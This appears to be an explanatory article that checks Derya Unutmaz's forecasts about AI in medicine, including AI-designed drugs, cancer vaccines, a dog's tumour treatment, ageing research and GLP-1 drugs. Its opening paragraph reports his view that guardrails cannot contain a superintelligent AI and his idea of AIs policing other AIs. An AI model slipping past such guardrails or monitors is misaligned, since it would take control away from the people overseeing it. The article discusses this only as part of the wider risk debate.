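Unutmaz considers people misusing AI a bigger danger than AI itself. He told Patrick that he was "absolutely not" worried about AI destroying humanity, but accepted that the chance of a worse world is "never zero". In 2025 he argued that AI has little reason to harm people because, unlike humans, it did not evolve by fighting over food. He also called it naive to think that developers could make AI perfectly safe through training, or that guardrails would contain a system smarter than its makers. He proposed building AIs that police other AIs, much as some immune cells restrain others that might attack healthy tissue, though he said he did not know how to do it technically. But an AI able to police a superintelligence would probably have to be about as capable, and its developers would have to make sure that it was safe too.

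## How have the predictions fared so far?

None of Unutmaz's main deadlines has passed. The earliest, for longevity escape velocity and a cure for cancer, fall in the mid-2030s. For now, his main predictions can be judged by whether AI is finding treatments faster, trials are getting shorter and lifespans are rising by more each year, as he described. He has also made smaller claims about the present and the near future, some of which can already be checked.

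| What he said | Verdict, December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI shortens the search for new drugs | Borne out | One company reaches a candidate drug in 12–18 months instead of 2.5–4 years |
| AI helps doctors find cancers they would miss | Borne out | Radiologists using AI found more breast cancers in a large randomised trial |
| GLP-1 drugs add about 5–10 years of life for some people | Not borne out | The SELECT trial points to a gain of about two years, if the benefit lasts for life |
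| An AI model designed a vaccine for a dog's melanoma | Not borne out as told | The dog had a different cancer, people did much of the work, and one tumour did not respond |
| Parkinson's drug targets found by o1 pro will go into trials | Unclear | He named no target, drug or trial |
| Models will be "ten times better" in three or four months | Unclear | He gave no measure of "better" |
| Escape velocity, a cure for cancer, treatments for every disease, reversal of ageing | Not yet due | Deadlines run from 2034 to 2046 |

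### Drugs designed with AI

As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. The FDA is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In a head-to-head trial, 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14 per cent on Sotyktu, an existing pill that blocks the same protein. Takeda's phase 3 results cover nearly 3,000 patients. According to AJMC (2026), about 3 per cent of those taking zasocitinib had serious adverse events, compared with less than 1 per cent on placebo.

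Zasocitinib looks like a good drug, but it is weak evidence for Unutmaz's forecast. Psoriasis already has treatments, and drugmakers already knew that blocking the drug's target protein works. Whether AI discovered zasocitinib is also debatable. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Its research president, Peter Tummino, described the same mixture of methods to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025). He has since said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for a compound his company identified in 2020.

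Rentosertib is a better test. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills people within two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the disease but do not reverse it. Insilico Medicine (2026), which is developing the drug, says its AI identified the protein to target and designed the molecule. In a phase 2a trial, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those taking the placebo.

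That result is encouraging, but the trial split only 71 patients into four groups of about 18, and its main purpose was to check safety. Insilico's phase 3 trial, which will compare rentosertib with placebo in about 320 patients over a year, will be much more informative. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. One of the lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well. That would be well before Unutmaz's 2035 date, though for only one disease.

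Rentosertib's history supports the first half of his argument. Insilico reports that it takes 12 to 18 months on average to choose a drug candidate ready for the last tests before human trials, compared with the industry's usual two and a half to four years. That saves one to three years. But the phase 3 trial alone will take about three years, with the usual placebo group and a full year of treatment. This does not contradict Unutmaz, who does not expect digital twins to shorten trials until the 2030s, but it means the most important part of his forecast has yet to begin.

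A third advanced candidate, GB-0895, is further from showing whether AI can find new biology. Generate Biomedicines used AI to optimise this antibody for severe asthma, which patients would need only every six months. The company plans to enrol 786 people in each of two phase 3 trials. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the main results are due between late 2028 and early 2029.

Other AI drug candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug never got beyond an early trial. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that AI drugs succeed more often than others in phase 1 trials, though the advantage may not last into later phases.

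Most drugs fail in those later phases. The FDA estimates that about 70 per cent of drugs pass phase 1, which mainly tests safety. About 33 per cent of those pass phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, and 25 to 30 per cent of those pass phase 3, which tests it in a larger group. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 6 or 7 per cent. If AI made every drug pass phase 1 but changed nothing else, the overall rate would rise only to between 8 and 10 per cent. To treat every disease, AI has to get better at choosing what to target in the body, and only later-phase trials can show whether it has.

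The number of drug candidates is also small for a forecast that covers all diseases. Insilico, one of the best-known companies in the field, has put forward 31 preclinical candidates, and regulators have cleared 13 of them for human trials.

### The Parkinson's targets

In March 2025, Unutmaz gave The Cognitive Revolution an example of AI discovering new biology. He said he had used o1 pro to analyse Parkinson's disease data for a friend. "It found new drug targets and this is going to go into clinical trials," he said.

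A drug target is usually a protein that researchers hope to block or activate. After finding one, they still have to find a molecule that acts on it, test that molecule in animals and get permission to try it in people. At Insilico's pace, a project that began in March 2025 would have had a candidate molecule between March and September 2026, with animal safety tests still to come. At the ordinary pace, it would not have one until late 2027 at the earliest. A trial could start much sooner if an approved drug already acted on the target.

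So the lack of a known trial after 21 months would not count against him. But he did not name the target, the friend, a drug or a company, which leaves nothing to look up in a trial register. A trial would show only that someone thought the idea was worth testing. AI will have found a useful target if a drug aimed at it helps patients.

### Cancer

Cancer treatment was improving long before AI chatbots appeared. In *Cancer Statistics, 2026*, the American Cancer Society's Rebecca Siegel and colleagues reported that 70 per cent of Americans diagnosed between 2015 and 2021 survived at least five years, after adjusting for deaths from other causes, up from 49 per cent of those diagnosed in the mid-1970s. The US death rate from cancer fell by 34 per cent between 1991 and 2023.

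Survival has therefore risen by about half a percentage point a year. At that rate the remaining 30 points would take some 60 years, so a complete cure within a decade would require a sharp break from the trend. These figures don't rule out such a break, because nearly everyone in them fell ill before AI models could reason about a treatment plan. Even if doctors began curing every cancer in 2035, five-year survival figures for those patients would not exist until 2040.

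Unutmaz puts much of his hope in personalised mRNA vaccines, which train the immune system to recognise mutations in one patient's tumour. The best evidence so far comes from a phase 2b trial by Moderna and Merck in 157 people whose melanoma had been surgically removed. Some received the immunotherapy drug Keytruda alone, and others also received a vaccine targeting up to 34 mutations in their tumour, selected by an algorithm. In January 2026 the companies reported that, after about five years, adding the vaccine had reduced the risk of recurrence or death by 49 per cent.

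If larger trials confirm these results, they are a major advance and support his choice of technology. They still fall far short of "100% curable", since some vaccinated patients relapsed or died. They also don't show the speed he predicts, since the trial began in 2019 and had taken about seven years to produce them by 2026.

### The dog in Australia

When Patrick asked how AI would make cancer curable, Unutmaz replied that it was "already making that happen" and cited the Australian dog. He said on FoundMyFitness that an AI model had designed "the precise mRNA molecule" for the dog's vaccine, and that he thought the cancer was a melanoma.

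The dog, Rosie, had advanced mast cell cancer, which starts in a type of immune cell, according to Bioplatforms Australia's *AI and genomics combine to create personalised cancer vaccine for dog* (2026). Chemotherapy and surgery had failed to shrink her tumours, IBTimes UK's *Australian Tech Founder Uses ChatGPT and AlphaFold to Design Dog Cancer Vaccine* reported. Her owner, Paul Conyngham, is a data engineer in Sydney with no background in biology.

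Conyngham asked ChatGPT for a plan and paid the University of New South Wales (UNSW) to sequence Rosie's DNA. He then searched the results for mutated proteins that a treatment could target, with help from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He found an existing immunotherapy that looked suitable, but its maker would not supply it, according to Fortune (2026). Pall Thordarson, the director of UNSW's RNA Institute, then used Conyngham's data to produce a vaccine in less than two months.

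Accounts differ on who designed the vaccine. The Scientist's *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer* credits Conyngham with choosing which parts of the proteins to use, while *Rosie's cancer vaccine shows promise, but headlines misstate what AI actually did* (2026) attributes its design and manufacture to university scientists. In both accounts, no AI model designed the vaccine by itself.

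Rosie received the vaccine in December 2025. One of her tumours shrank by 75 per cent, but another did not respond. This was a partial response, not a cure, because a single resistant tumour can still be fatal. The case is better evidence for another of Unutmaz's claims, that AI lets people without formal training do scientific work. Conyngham got far enough with ChatGPT and AlphaFold to persuade a leading laboratory to help him, though he still needed that help.

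### Finding breast cancer earlier

AI has been more clearly successful at detecting cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent when two radiologists read each scan without AI. False alarms were no more common with AI.

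For every 100 women with breast cancer, AI helped radiologists find about seven more at screening. Unutmaz makes the much larger claim that AI can detect some breast cancers years before a radiologist can. The trial did not test that, but it did count the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, many of which earlier detection should catch at screening instead. There were 12 per cent fewer in the AI group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It will take longer to establish whether the extra detections save lives.

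### Reversing ageing

The most striking result for AI in ageing research comes from OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a company that works on extending healthy life. They used GPT-4b micro, an experimental protein-design model, to redesign two of the four Yamanaka factors, the proteins that can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. According to FoundMyFitness, more than 30 per cent of the model's versions of one factor, SOX2, worked better than the natural protein, and nearly half of its versions of the other, KLF4, beat the best combinations from the SOX2 round. Cells given the best new proteins produced over 50 times as much of certain stem cell markers as cells given the natural ones.

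This is biological design that laboratory tests confirmed, and it goes further than explaining an old experiment. But the markers that rose 50-fold measure how strongly the proteins push a cell towards becoming a stem cell, not how much younger the cell is. Cells that fully become stem cells can form tumours in the body. Partial reprogramming has to stop before that point, so a stronger push may make it harder to control. The team also reported better repair of DNA damage, again only in cells.

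Partial reprogramming has meanwhile entered human trials. In January 2026 the American company Life Biosciences announced that the FDA had cleared its gene therapy, ER-100, for a first trial in people. Doctors inject it into the eyes of patients with glaucoma or a type of optic nerve stroke. The therapy carries three of the Yamanaka factors, which patients switch on by taking an antibiotic.

The trial is an important step towards what Unutmaz predicts, and 15 to 20 years would be enough time for several more. But it is a phase 1 trial, designed mainly to test safety. The eye is also an easier place to start than most of the body, because it is small, partly sealed off and easy for doctors to examine. Even if the treatment works there, researchers would still need to find out how to treat an 80-year-old's heart, muscles and brain together.

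### How far away is escape velocity?

Life expectancy in the United States rose from 78.4 years in 2023 to 79.0 in 2024, the National Center for Health Statistics reported in January 2026. Much of that gain came from recovery from COVID-19 and a fall in drug overdose deaths. Life expectancy was already 78.8 in 2019, before the pandemic, so it rose by an average of only 0.04 years annually over the next five years, while escape velocity requires an annual gain of more than 1 year.

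Life expectancy at birth also doesn't measure how many years a 65-year-old can expect to have left, which is what matters to someone that age hoping to outlive ageing. That number rose by about 0.2 years in 2024, to 19.7, and would have to rise five times as fast to reach escape velocity.

Unutmaz expects progress to be exponential, so his prediction can be partly checked before 2035. If the annual gain in life expectancy at 65 grew at a steady percentage rate from 0.2 years in 2024 to 1 year in 2035, it would reach about half a year by 2030. Several years of gains that size, outside the recovery from a pandemic, would be strong evidence that he was right. If the gain is still around 0.2 years in 2030, nearly all of the acceleration would have to come in the last five years for his prediction to hold.

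### Do GLP-1 drugs add five to ten years?

The SELECT trial, which FoundMyFitness cites alongside his remarks, is the best available check on Unutmaz's estimate for people who are obese or chronically ill. Lincoff and colleagues, who published the results in 2023, followed 17,604 overweight or obese people with heart disease. Over about 3.3 years, 4.3 per cent of those taking semaglutide died, compared with 5.2 per cent of those on placebo. The death rate was 19 per cent lower in the semaglutide group.

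An adult's risk of dying doubles with about every eight years of age, so a death rate 19 per cent lower is roughly that of people 2.4 years younger (0.5 to the power of 2.4/8 is about 0.81). If the benefit lasted for life, semaglutide would add at most about 2.4 years. At the most favourable end of the trial's margin of error, a 29 per cent reduction, the limit is just under four years. To add five years, the drug would have to cut the death rate by at least 35 per cent.

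Some people could gain more than the average, especially those who are severely obese and start young, whom SELECT did not study. Unutmaz may be right about them, but the trial does not support his figure for the broad group he described.

The drugs are also a poor example of what AI can do. Chemists at Novo Nordisk developed semaglutide by modifying a natural gut hormone, and the FDA first approved it in 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out. The drugs show that medicine can make large advances without AI, which supports his prediction of longer lives but not his reason for expecting them so soon.

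### "Ten times better"

In March 2025, Unutmaz told The Cognitive Revolution that ChatGPT had become ten times better at medical questions in the previous three or four months. He expected another tenfold improvement in the next three or four months, or by about July 2025.

Whether the improvement was tenfold depends on what Unutmaz was counting. If a model goes from answering 90 per cent of questions correctly to 99 per cent, it makes a tenth as many mistakes, but its share of correct answers grows by only a tenth. He was talking about hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, which suggests he meant errors. He gave no error rate for either date.

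Other measures show slower growth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) timed skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software, and found the task length at which AI models succeeded half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which amounts to an increase of 35 to 50 per cent in three or four months. Progress was faster in 2024, but still far below tenfold in four months.

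Unutmaz's own later estimates are lower too. In 2026 he told Patrick that AI was doubling in intelligence "every few months", but a tenfold gain in three or four months would require doubling about every month. He also said current models were "probably 10 times or maybe more" better than o1-preview, released in September 2024. By that estimate, a tenfold improvement took more than a year.
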